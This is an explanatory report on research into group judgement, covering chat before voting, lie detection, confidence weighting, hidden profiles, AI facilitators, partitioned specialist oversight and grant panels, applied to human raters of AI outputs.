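### Chatting before a true-or-false vote

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, compared group votes on yes-or-no questions with and without prior discussion. At the University of Pittsburgh, 250 students judged the truth of statements about politics and general knowledge, including politicians' claims that fact-checkers had assessed. They voted in groups of five, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. Some groups could chat for up to three minutes before voting, while others could not communicate.

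Overall, the majority was right 53% of the time without chat and 60% with it, but the effect varied greatly by statement. Burdea and Woon sorted the statements by how many students had leaned towards the right answer before the group stage.

| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, chat | Majority correct, no chat | Majority correct, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
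| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

On easy statements, chat made individual students more accurate but the majority vote less accurate. Without chat, each student was right 77% of the time and the majority of five was right 92% of the time, as expected if they voted independently. With chat, individual accuracy rose to 81%, so independent votes would have made the majority right about 95% of the time. It was right only 83% of the time, probably because students who had chatted tended to make the same mistakes.

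The same loss of independence helped on hard statements. Most students were wrong about these, so a majority vote without chat was even less accurate than a single student. Chat made individual students more accurate and removed most of the gap between them and the majority vote. In all three categories, the majority vote of five students who had chatted was about as accurate as one of those students.

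The students used the chat to share related facts and raise doubts, especially about hard statements. Discussion therefore did not simply strengthen the initial majority, as seeing votes had in the experiment by Becker and colleagues. Even with discussion, though, the students were right about hard statements less than half the time. To use discussion only where it helps, a company would need to know which items mislead most of its raters, and it cannot tell this from the votes alone.

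### Spotting lies

People are bad at telling whether a stranger is lying, and even when they are right, they can rarely prove it. In *Group discussion improves lie detection*, Klein and Epley (2015) tested whether groups of three would do better than individuals. Participants watched videos of people making statements and judged each statement true or false, either alone or after a discussion. In the first two experiments, groups were right 61.7% and 60.3% of the time, while individuals were right just under 54% of the time in both, according to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015).

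A third experiment used more serious lies. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* explains that the clips came from *Golden Balls*, a British television show whose contestants could win as much as £100,000 by judging when others were lying. Groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%. The gap was smaller, and the groups barely beat chance.

The groups' size explains little of the gap in the first two experiments. If three people judge independently and are each right 53.6% of the time, their majority will be right only about 55% of the time, five or six points below the groups' accuracy. Medical Xpress reports that Klein and Epley attribute the advantage to the discussion itself rather than to pooling individual opinions. *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, states that the groups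 were better than individuals at recognising lies but not true statements.

Klein and Epley considered two explanations: discussion might help a group find its most accurate member, or it might bring out observations that the members can combine. They concluded that groups did more than make the most of the little accuracy their members already had, which favours the second explanation. One person may notice a long pause and another an implausible detail. The others can often confirm that the pause happened, though nobody can prove it was a sign of lying. Raters of AI outputs could pool clues in the same way, for example if one notices an odd citation and another a figure that seems too large.

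Other studies of lie detection make the benefit look less certain. Hamlin and colleagues gave 250 people written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. After judging each account, most participants read the verdicts and reasons of between one and 13 earlier participants and could change their minds. A control group read only a short summary of the account. Across all conditions, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. The difference in improvement between the control group and people who had read one other person's reasons narrowly missed statistical significance. Reading more people's reasons made no significant difference.

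Participants in that study could not reply to each other to ask questions or point out mistakes. But live groups have not always done better than individuals either. Hamlin and colleagues cite an experiment by Culhane and colleagues (2013) in which pairs were no more accurate than individuals. They also cite one by Park and colleagues (2000) that found no significant advantage for groups of three to six, although its participants judged only two speakers.

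## Pairs of unequal ability, and how they weigh each other's opinions

When nobody can prove the answer, a group has to decide whose opinion to trust, and some members usually deserve more trust than others. Psychologists have studied this most precisely with pairs of people looking for a faint target on a screen. Both people look at the same display, so neither has information the other lacks, but one may be much better at spotting the target.

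### Two people looking for a faint target

The experiment on pairs that AISI cites is from *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). Two people saw six striped patches twice in quick succession, for less than a tenth of a second each time. In one of the two displays, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision, and then they learned the right answer.

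The researchers varied how much the target stood out and plotted how often each person chose the second display. The steepness of this curve is the person's sensitivity. The curve is steep for someone who sees well, because a small difference in contrast moves them from nearly always choosing the first display to nearly always choosing the second, and almost flat for someone who mostly guesses. The researchers also plotted a curve for each pair's joint decisions, so they could compare the pair's sensitivity with that of its better member.

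In 15 pairs whose members had fairly similar sensitivity, the joint decisions were more sensitive than those of the better member. In another 14 pairs, the members could tell each other only which display they had chosen, and the computer picked one of them at random to decide. These pairs did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. However, 11 pairs who could talk but never learned the right answers outperformed their better member. This is encouraging for rating AI outputs, since raters often never find out whether they were right.

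*Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion in a change detection task* describes a similar gain when people looked for changes in natural scenes. People who judged the same scenes twice on their own did not improve, so a second look does not explain the gain.

### What confidence leaves out

Bahrami and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the two people share only how confident they are. Each person perceives the true difference in contrast plus a random error of typical size *σ*, so sensitivity is proportional to 1/*σ*. A person's confidence is the perceived difference divided by *σ*, which is positive if they favour the second display and negative if they favour the first. The pair adds the two confidence values and follows the sign of the total, so when they disagree, they choose the more confident person's answer.

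On average the two numbers add up to *d*(1/*σ*₁ + 1/*σ*₂). Dividing by *σ* has given each number a random error of size 1, and two independent errors of size 1 combine into an error of size √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore:

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2

If *s*₁ is the better member's sensitivity and *s*₂ is the weaker member's, the pair beats the better member only if (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 > *s*₁, which simplifies to *s*₂ > (√2 − 1)*s*₁. Talking therefore helps only if the weaker member has more than about 41% of the stronger member's sensitivity.

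An ideal pair would share both what they perceived and how large their errors tend to be. They would divide each perceived difference by *σ*² instead of *σ*, which gives the weaker member less influence. Their sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better member's.

The percentages in the table show how often each of the two formulas would be right about a target that the better member spots 84% of the time.

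| | Sensitivities 1 and 0.8 | Sensitivities 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Better member alone | 1 (84%) | 1 (84%) |
| Weaker member alone | 0.8 (79%) | 0.3 (62%) |
| Pair sharing confidence | 1.27 (90%) | 0.92 (82%) |
| Ideal pair | 1.28 (90%) | 1.04 (85%) |

Members of a pair who are similar in ability lose almost nothing by sharing only their confidence. If their abilities are very different, the better member would do better to ignore her partner, although an ideal pair could still gain something from his opinion.

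The members of a pair do not communicate how reliable their perception is separately from what they perceived. Someone who is "fairly sure" may have perceived a large difference with poor eyesight or a small one with good eyesight. The listener hears only the ratio of these two quantities and cannot work out either one. A novice may be fairly sure that a program is broken because the code looks very strange to him, while an experienced programmer is fairly sure because of one small detail. The programmer's opinion should count for more, even though both express the same confidence.

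To test the prediction about unequal pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one member's display on some trials. The pairs' advantage disappeared, and in most cases where the weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity, the pair did worse than the stronger member alone. However, the noise switched between the two members at random, so they could not learn whom to trust.

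Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, removed this difficulty by giving the noise to the same person throughout. Participants learned after each trial who had been right. Even so, the 15 pairs who talked did significantly worse than their better member. Another 15 pairs, who could not talk and saw only each other's confidence on a five-point scale, did no worse than their better member. The researchers suspect that people who talk tend to assume their partner's opinions are as reliable as their own.

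When both people had equally clear displays, by contrast, pairs who only talked did best, and pairs who also had to use the confidence scale gained less. A company therefore could not expect a confidence scale to improve every discussion.

These experiments leave out much of what raters do when they discuss an output. Participants could give little reason for thinking they had seen a patch flash by, so they mostly discussed how sure they were. Raters can also point to evidence in the output, such as a line of code or a missing citation.

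### Following the more confident person

If pairs gain only by comparing confidence, a company could skip the discussion, ask each rater how confident they are and use the more confident rater's verdict. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this with 38 people who did the same visual task alone. He adjusted their confidence ratings so that habitually confident people would not dominate, and paired people of similar accuracy who never met. The more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Using the most confident answer from three people raised this to 71.9%. The rule also worked for questions about which of two European countries was larger or had more people.

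Koriat then ran two tasks in which participants judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. He deliberately included many pairs that mislead most people.

| | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| More confident answer | 85.9% | 19.9% |

On the deceptive items, the more confident answer in each pair was right less often than either member's own answers. The less confident answer was right 31.9% of the time, so pairs would have done better by choosing it instead.

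Koriat's explanation is that people answer by drawing on a few clues from a pool that everyone shares, and feel confident when those clues point to the same answer. When asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, most people think of clues that favour Sydney, such as its fame. People who think only of these clues choose Sydney and feel sure, while those who choose Canberra have often thought of clues for both cities and feel less sure. Confidence therefore shows how popular an answer is likely to be, and is a guide to the truth only where the popular answer is right. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* notes that the pattern has appeared in many domains.

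In these experiments the rule gained 3.4 points on ordinary items and lost 6.7 on deceptive ones. At those rates it would beat the better member if fewer than about a third of the items were deceptive, but a company rating AI outputs doesn't know this share. The losses would also fall on the outputs that most raters already misjudge. A confidence-weighted vote, including one among judges of an AI debate, could have the same problem.

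Koriat's participants never spoke to each other, so the experiment does not show that real pairs would fail in this way. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that in his later studies, pairs kept relying on confidence even when it was misleading, and did worse than individuals. But in the experiments on logic puzzles, groups often sided with a less confident member who had a good argument. Similarly, someone who knows that Australia's parliament is in Canberra can give that as a reason for thinking Canberra is the capital, as well as saying how sure she is.

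Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, analysed 29 pairs who had done the visual task, comparing each pair's joint decisions with the two members' private verdicts combined by Koriat's rule. The members of every pair saw each other's confidence ratings, and about half of the pairs could also talk. The rule was as accurate as the joint decisions when the weaker member had more than about 80% of the stronger member's sensitivity, but less accurate when the members were less similar. It was more accurate than the stronger member alone only when the weaker member had more than about 60% of the stronger member's sensitivity.

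Interaction helped unequal pairs because, when they disagreed, they more often followed the member who tended to be confident when right and doubtful when wrong. However, pairs who could talk did not differ significantly from those who only saw each other's ratings, so the result is evidence that learning whom to trust helped, but it doesn't show that exchanging reasons did. Participants also found out the right answer after every trial, which would have made it easier to learn whom to trust.

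Talking may at least help people understand how confident their partner is. Bang and colleagues cite Fusaroli and colleagues (2012), who analysed the conversations in the original experiment. Pairs gained more if both members used the same family of expressions, such as "slightly sure" and "very sure", than if one spoke of being sure and the other of knowing.

### A bias towards equal weight

Even when people have good information about each other's ability, they make too little use of it. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, estimated how much weight people gave their partner's opinion and compared it with the best possible weighting. In the experiment, 98 men in Denmark, Iran and China did a similar visual task in pairs, with 256 trials per pair (Medical Xpress, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions*, 2015).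 When partners disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the final decision.

The better members were right about 70% of the time, so the researchers reckoned they should have deferred in about 30% of disagreements. They deferred in more than 40%. The weaker members should have deferred in about 70% but did so in only about half. Both groups therefore acted as if they were closer in ability than they were.

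A pair can lose a lot of accuracy by following its weaker member too often. Suppose the better member is right in 70% of disagreements, and the pair follows her in a random 60% of them and her partner in the rest. The pair will be right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%, of disagreements, compared with 70% if it always followed her. Real pairs should lose less than this, because they can use confidence to decide whose answer to follow.

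The bias did not differ significantly between the three countries. It persisted when the researchers showed participants a running record of each member's performance, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker member, and when they paid for correct decisions. Bahador Bahrami, the study's senior author, suggests that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes or avoid making their partner feel excluded. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, people also tend to match each other's confidence, which makes differences in ability even harder to notice.

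Whether pairs record private decisions before they talk may also matter. *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, by Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues, reports that pairs who did so showed the bias. Pairs of unequal ability did better if they negotiated straight away, perhaps because the weaker member had not yet committed to an answer. This is a problem for a company, which needs private verdicts to tell whether discussion is helping.

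A simple majority vote gives everyone equal weight, so equality bias in discussion is not by itself a reason to prefer voting. Suppose three raters judge independently, and one is right 90% of the time while the others are each right 60% of the time. Their majority will be right 79.2% of the time, almost 11 points less often than the best rater alone. Discussion could therefore beat the vote even if the group gave the best rater only a little more weight than the others. It would have to make her more influential without giving the same influence to someone who merely sounds like an expert.

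### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how someone with no knowledge of a field can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice cannot rely on his own opinion and has no time to become an expert. He can look at the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, and their credentials, possible biases and track records. Goldman finds difficulties with all of these, but does not conclude that the novice must trust blindly.

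Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check and often cannot judge as support for the conclusion. He may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and take this as a sign of greater knowledge. But an experienced debater or a well-coached witness can give quick, smooth answers without knowing more.

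A rater has an advantage over a juror in judging a colleague's claim, because he can ask her to demonstrate it. If she says that a program fails on an empty file, they can run it on one. But if she says that it uses the wrong statistical test, he may have little evidence except how well she answers his questions.

The number of experts who share an opinion is useful evidence only if they have judged the question for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if he is usually right. More generally, a second person's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first person when he is right than when he is wrong.

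Suppose a program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a rater who is right 70% of the time calls it safe. The probability that it is safe is now 70%. If a second, equally accurate rater independently calls it safe too, the probability rises to about 84%. But if the second rater agrees with the first 80% of the time whether he is right or wrong, her agreement leaves the probability at 70%.

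In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about opinions that are not independent is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might be informative if she chose carefully whom to follow. Among raters, though, the safest opinions to count are those they recorded before the discussion, because colleagues who agree after an expert has spoken may add nothing to what she said.

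Credentials have a similar weakness. Experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and beliefs of the field, so credentials are worth little if the field itself is unreliable. A company can check its raters' qualifications more easily than a novice can, and can tell the panel about them. But qualifications are still a rough guide, since a degree in computer science does not show that someone is good at finding security holes.

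Evidence of bias is often easier for outsiders to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 5% of reports funded by drug companies and 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations. But both experts may have something to gain, or their whole field may share a bias that a novice cannot see. Evidence of bias seldom helps to choose between two raters, because the same company usually pays both on the same terms. If it pays them per item, both may prefer to agree quickly.

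Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can use it even if they could not have judged the expert's earlier answers at the time, because a statement can become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A car owner who cannot diagnose a fault can likewise tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. However, novices rarely have access to such records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about the whole approach of judging the experts when one cannot judge the issue.

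For fellow raters, track records are the most useful of these signs, because a company can create them by mixing items with known answers into the work and measuring how often each rater gets them right. Showing these records to the panel probably won't be enough, since people who could see running scores in the experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues still gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight. The company could instead weight the raters' verdicts itself after they have given them.

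If raters judge yes-or-no questions independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate method is to weight each vote by log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The better rater's answer should therefore be chosen even if five of the weaker raters disagree, but few panels would let one member overrule five in a discussion.

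Weights based on raters' past accuracy depend on the items used to measure it. A company can measure accuracy on programs it can later test, or on questions an expert has already answered. A rater who does well on those may be no better than her colleagues on outputs too difficult for anyone to check, and the company would have no results with which to find out.

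## Groups in which each member holds different facts

A rater's track record shows how often she is right, but not what she knows about a particular item. Three equally reliable raters may each know something that the other two don't. Suppose an AI system answers that a herbal supplement improves sleep. All three raters know two reasons to accept the answer: it cites a published trial, and a respected health website agrees with it. Each rater also knows one reason to reject it. Rater A knows that the trial had only 20 participants, rater B knows that the manufacturer paid for the trial, and rater C knows that a later trial found no benefit. For simplicity, all five reasons count equally.

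| | Reasons to accept | Reasons to reject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A alone | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| Rater B alone | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| Rater C alone | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| All three together | 2 | 3 | Reject |

When each rater holds different facts, the group can vote unanimously for the wrong verdict. Psychologists call this arrangement of facts a hidden profile, because the members can't see the case for the right option until they put their facts together.

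Weighting the votes by confidence makes the result worse. Suppose that the answer is initially as likely to be right as wrong, and that each reason doubles the odds in its own direction. Each rater then puts the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the answer, or 67%. A confidence-weighted vote multiplies the three raters' odds to give 8 to 1, or 89%, because it counts the two shared reasons three times. Taken together, the five reasons give odds of 2 to 1 against the answer, or a 33% chance that it is right. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* that this kind of vote assumes that people base their verdicts on material they do not share.

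No other way of combining the verdicts would help. If all three raters had known the same single reason to reject, they would have given the same verdicts with the same confidence, and accepting would have been correct. The company can tell whether the raters share one reason or have different ones only by learning what their reasons are, and discussion is the obvious way to do that.

### A student election with divided facts

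Stasser and Titus introduced this design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Students at Miami University in Ohio read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Each candidate had 16 attributes, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good attributes and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest were neutral.

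In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of his four bad ones. Each member got a different selection, so the four students together still had every fact. A third set of groups was similar, except that two members' facts favoured B and the other two's favoured C. The researchers warned all the students that their colleagues might have different information.

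| Facts before discussion | Members who preferred A at first | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 83% |
| Divided, favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Divided, favouring B for some and C for others | 21% | 12% |

Discussion helped when every member already had all the facts, but it did not increase support for A in the groups that needed discussion most. In the groups whose facts favoured B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it.

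A vote at the start would have produced nearly the same decisions. In 47 of the 56 groups, one candidate began with more supporters than any other, and 43 of these groups chose that candidate. Seven groups with divided facts did choose A, but each already had at least two members who preferred A.

The students had to hand back their descriptions before the discussion, so they could use only what they remembered, whereas raters can usually keep the output in front of them. But most groups still chose badly in later experiments that let people keep their facts on screen.

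*Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when each member had only some of the facts than when every member had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups also talked substantially more about facts everybody knew than about facts only one member knew. Groups of AI models make many of the same mistakes, so replacing human raters with a panel of models would not avoid the problem.

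These studies measure how groups cope with a hidden profile, but they do not measure how often one occurs. Stasser and Titus describe four ways of dividing seven arguments for one option and four for another among three people. In three of them, each person has more arguments for the better option, so a vote picks it without discussion. The vote fails only if most of the arguments for the better option are private and those for the worse one are shared. AI outputs may well produce this pattern, because every rater sees the same fluent text and references, while the reasons for doubt often come from what one rater has read or worked on.

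### Why private facts have so little influence

Part of the explanation is that a fact has more chances to come up when more people know it. If each rater mentions any given fact they know with probability *p*, the group hears a fact known to one rater with probability *p* and a fact known to all three with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. At *p* = 0.3, these probabilities are 30% and 66%, and the raters of the sleep supplement would mention all three reasons for rejection in fewer than 3% of discussions. Even at *p* = 0.7, they would do so in only 34%.

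Raters also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, that option is usually wrong, so a member who holds a fact against it has less reason to mention it. Stasser and Titus found signs of this when they asked students to write down what they remembered. After discussions in which the facts had been divided among members, students remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most had already read them. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, which other members could have told them.

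Repeating a shared fact should not distort the judgement of a listener who counts it only once. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much private information it discussed. But *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people often fail to discount repetition, and so treat an argument they have heard three times as stronger than one they have heard once.

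People can choose wrongly even after hearing every fact, so members' failure to share what they know is only part of the problem. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant a share of the facts about some job candidates. Instead of holding a discussion, participants then read the record of one in which all the facts came out. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. Once people have a favourite, they tend to judge new facts by whether they support it.

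A much larger experiment also shows a gap between hearing the facts and using them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three imaginary cities for a sporting event. The best city had six more good points than bad ones, while its main rival had only two more, but each member's own facts favoured the rival. Only 31% of the groups that had no help chose the best city, though 60% would have chosen it if they had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned. Roughly half of the groups that mentioned enough facts to identify the best city therefore chose a different one.

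One objection is that the participants may have had different priorities. Someone who cares a lot about the weather could reasonably reject a count that gives every fact one point. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this by giving all members the same preferences and paying them for good decisions, but their groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

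A member who mentions a fact that only she knows can also lose some standing. The National Communication Association describes research in which people who mentioned shared facts seemed more competent and had more influence. Other members can confirm a shared fact, but they have only the speaker's word for one they don't know. They may respond coolly, which makes her less likely to repeat it. Rater C could avoid much of this by showing the others the later sleep trial.

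In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that groups whose members held different facts made better decisions than those members had made on average before talking, but worse ones than they could have made without faults in their discussion. They attributed the shortfall mainly to groups sharing too little information overall, and less to their sharing a biased selection of it.

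### What helps groups to pool their facts

Groups do better when they believe the facts contain a definite answer. In Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), groups had to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When the researchers divided the critical clues among the members, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case named the right suspect, compared with 35% of the groups that believed the evidence was insufficient and they had to make a judgement. The groups trying to solve the case also talked more about the critical clues. A company could tell its raters to look for a decisive reason before they exchange opinions, but with difficult AI outputs it could not honestly promise that one exists.

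Familiarity may also help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when some clues were private. The strangers mostly added up their opinions, while the other groups pooled their information. Raters who meet once in a chat window are like the strangers. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* lists some easier measures from a review of the research, such as asking members to recall what they know before the meeting.

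Another approach is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the choice the group is leaning towards. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. The paper adds that the benefit may be smaller when the way facts are divided among members makes the right answer harder to find.

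Two experiments with AI facilitators gave different results. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, some groups had a language model that prompted quiet members to contribute and kept a running list of pros and cons, but had no information about the cities. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and more of them had every member contribute a new fact (61% versus 39%). However, the share that chose the best city did not differ significantly (23% versus 31% without help). Neither a human facilitator nor a written reminder to share information improved the decisions.

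Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with 138 groups of three, who chose between candidates for an academic job. Their facilitator, which used a newer model and had no access to the candidates' ratings, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The share of groups in which all three members chose the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%.

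The task was easier in one important respect, because each member's facts favoured a different candidate. One person in each group therefore had reason to support the right candidate from the start, and there was no wrong majority to overcome. The researchers had also told everyone exactly how to score the candidates. A vote would have ended in a three-way tie. Breaking the tie at random would have given the right answer a third of the time, about as often as groups without a facilitator reached it unanimously.

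Córdova and colleagues' scoring may also exaggerate the improvement in judgement, because it counted a group as a failure if two members chose correctly and one did not. The facilitator made groups much more likely to agree, so some of the gain may have come from persuading a last dissenter in groups where the right candidate already had a majority. Even with a facilitator, groups exchanged few private facts. Of the six private facts that members held about the right candidate, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a facilitator and 2.3 when the facilitator wrote to the whole group.

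Since early preferences harm judgement so much, a company might do better to pool the facts before anyone judges. Each rater could write down the relevant facts she knows, and new raters could read the combined list before forming an opinion. The student election gives some reason to expect this to work, because most students who read everything at the outset preferred the best candidate. It would take more rater time and still depend on the first raters recognising which of their facts matter.

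### Ruling out answers without a conversation

Specialists can sometimes combine what they know without exchanging reasons. Suppose a patient's illness must be a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or digestive system. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without being able to name the illness. If the lung specialist and the neurologist also rule out diseases in their own fields, only the digestive system is left, although none of the three could have reached that answer alone.

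*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses specialists' knowledge of their own fields to measure how often an AI system is right. Each question needs only one specialist, picked at random, who says whether the correct answer belongs to their field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no gives a complementary label, which is an option known to be wrong.

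The company then counts how often the AI avoids the options that specialists have ruled out. This overstates the AI's accuracy, because an AI can avoid one wrong option by choosing another. But the error is predictable. Suppose each question has *K* options. An AI that chooses the right one never picks the ruled-out option. One that chooses wrongly picks it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If the AI's true accuracy is *A*, it therefore avoids the ruled-out option with probability:

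*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1)

Rearranging this gives the estimator:

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose the specialists have ruled out one of four options on each of 300 questions, and the AI avoids the ruled-out option on 270 of them. Then *q* is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. As a check, an AI that is wrong on 30% of questions should pick the ruled-out option on a third of those, which is 10% of all the questions.

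The estimate is correct on average, but the formula multiplies any chance error in *q* by *K* − 1. To be as precise as a test with known answers, the method needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many questions. That is about 3.9 times as many in this example, and 71 times with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. If the company also has some known answers, it can combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

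Yin and colleagues tried the method on existing tests, using small AI models. The table compares their accuracy estimates with the accuracy they measured using the complete answer key, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Complete answer key | Ruled-out options only | Combined with some known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
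| Advanced science (GPQA) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |

Most of the estimates are close. Results on the science test are less stable because it has few questions. The method also did well at sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, with an estimate of 68.8% against 70.4% from known answers. As the formula for precision would predict, it did poorly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, with an estimate of 10.8% against 19.4%.

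The researchers also used the estimates as feedback for programs that automatically search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests. Some of this advantage may have come from the automatic search itself, and the researchers reported results for whichever of two versions of the feedback worked better.

No specialists took part in any of these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys, so the results show that the arithmetic works when every label is correct. Real specialists make mistakes. If 5% of the ruled-out options in the earlier example were the right answer, the AI would avoid the ruled-out option 87% of the time instead of 90%, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%.

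The method also requires each question to have a fixed list of options with exactly one right answer, and each option to belong to one specialist's field. Many illnesses involve more than one field, and many AI outputs are essays or programs with no list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could be divided this way, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug comes from their part.

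Where these conditions hold, the method avoids many of the problems with discussion. The specialists do not hear each other's opinions, so nobody has to speak up against a majority. They do not need to see the AI's answer either, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway them. But each specialist must know enough to rule out an option alone. None of the three doubts about the sleep supplement was enough on its own to reject the answer, so those raters would still have to combine their reasons.

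## Grant reviewers and doctors who discuss before deciding

Research funders and hospitals often ask experts to discuss a case before deciding, even when nobody can look up the right answer. A grant reviewer cannot know whether a proposed study will succeed, and a doctor looking at a photograph of an eye may have no better test available. Raters of difficult AI outputs are in a similar position, though few have as much training or practice.

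### How a grant panel reaches a score

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), three panel members read each application in advance, and each writes a critique and gives a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discusses only the better-scoring half of the applications, as Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) explain in *Your comments are meaner than your score*. The three reviewers state their scores and summarise their critiques, the other members join in, and the three announce their final scores. Everyone else then scores in private, but anyone who goes outside the announced range should say so. The application's final score is the average across the whole panel.

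Most members therefore score applications that they did not review themselves. In *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) surveyed 671 scientists who had recently served on panels. 79% thought the discussions allowed members who had not reviewed an application to give it a well-informed score. But one respondent wrote that people just decide which reviewer or argument they like more and vote accordingly.

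*A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* (Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) compared 472 scores from before and after panel meetings, some held in person and some by teleconference. Discussion changed scores little on average, but it moved at least 10% of applications across a potential funding line, some up and some down. The scores alone cannot show how many of these changes were improvements.

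Carpenter and colleagues also found that discussion often made scores less favourable. Panels may have noticed real flaws, but reviewers can become harsher without hearing any argument. In an experiment described in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, reviewers saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers and could then change their own. In the 160 cases where the scores shown were close to the real ones, 40 reviewers lowered their scores and 14 raised them.

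Real NIH scores also leave it unclear what changes reviewers' minds. According to *NIH peer review*, only 43% of the assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also changed their scores for individual criteria, such as innovation and method. The others may not have updated the form, or they may have moved their overall scores towards their colleagues' scores without changing their opinion of specific strengths or weaknesses.

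### Agreement within panels and between panels

Even without ground truth, researchers can test whether discussion helps by sending the same grant applications to separate panels. If discussion helps reviewers recognise good proposals, the panels should agree with each other more after each has discussed the applications separately than they did before.

Disagreement between panels limits how accurate they can be, although agreement would not prove them right. If two panels give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 applications, one of them must be wrong each time. That makes at least 30 mistakes in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy cannot be higher than 85%. A company could use the same test on panels that rate AI outputs it has no way to check.

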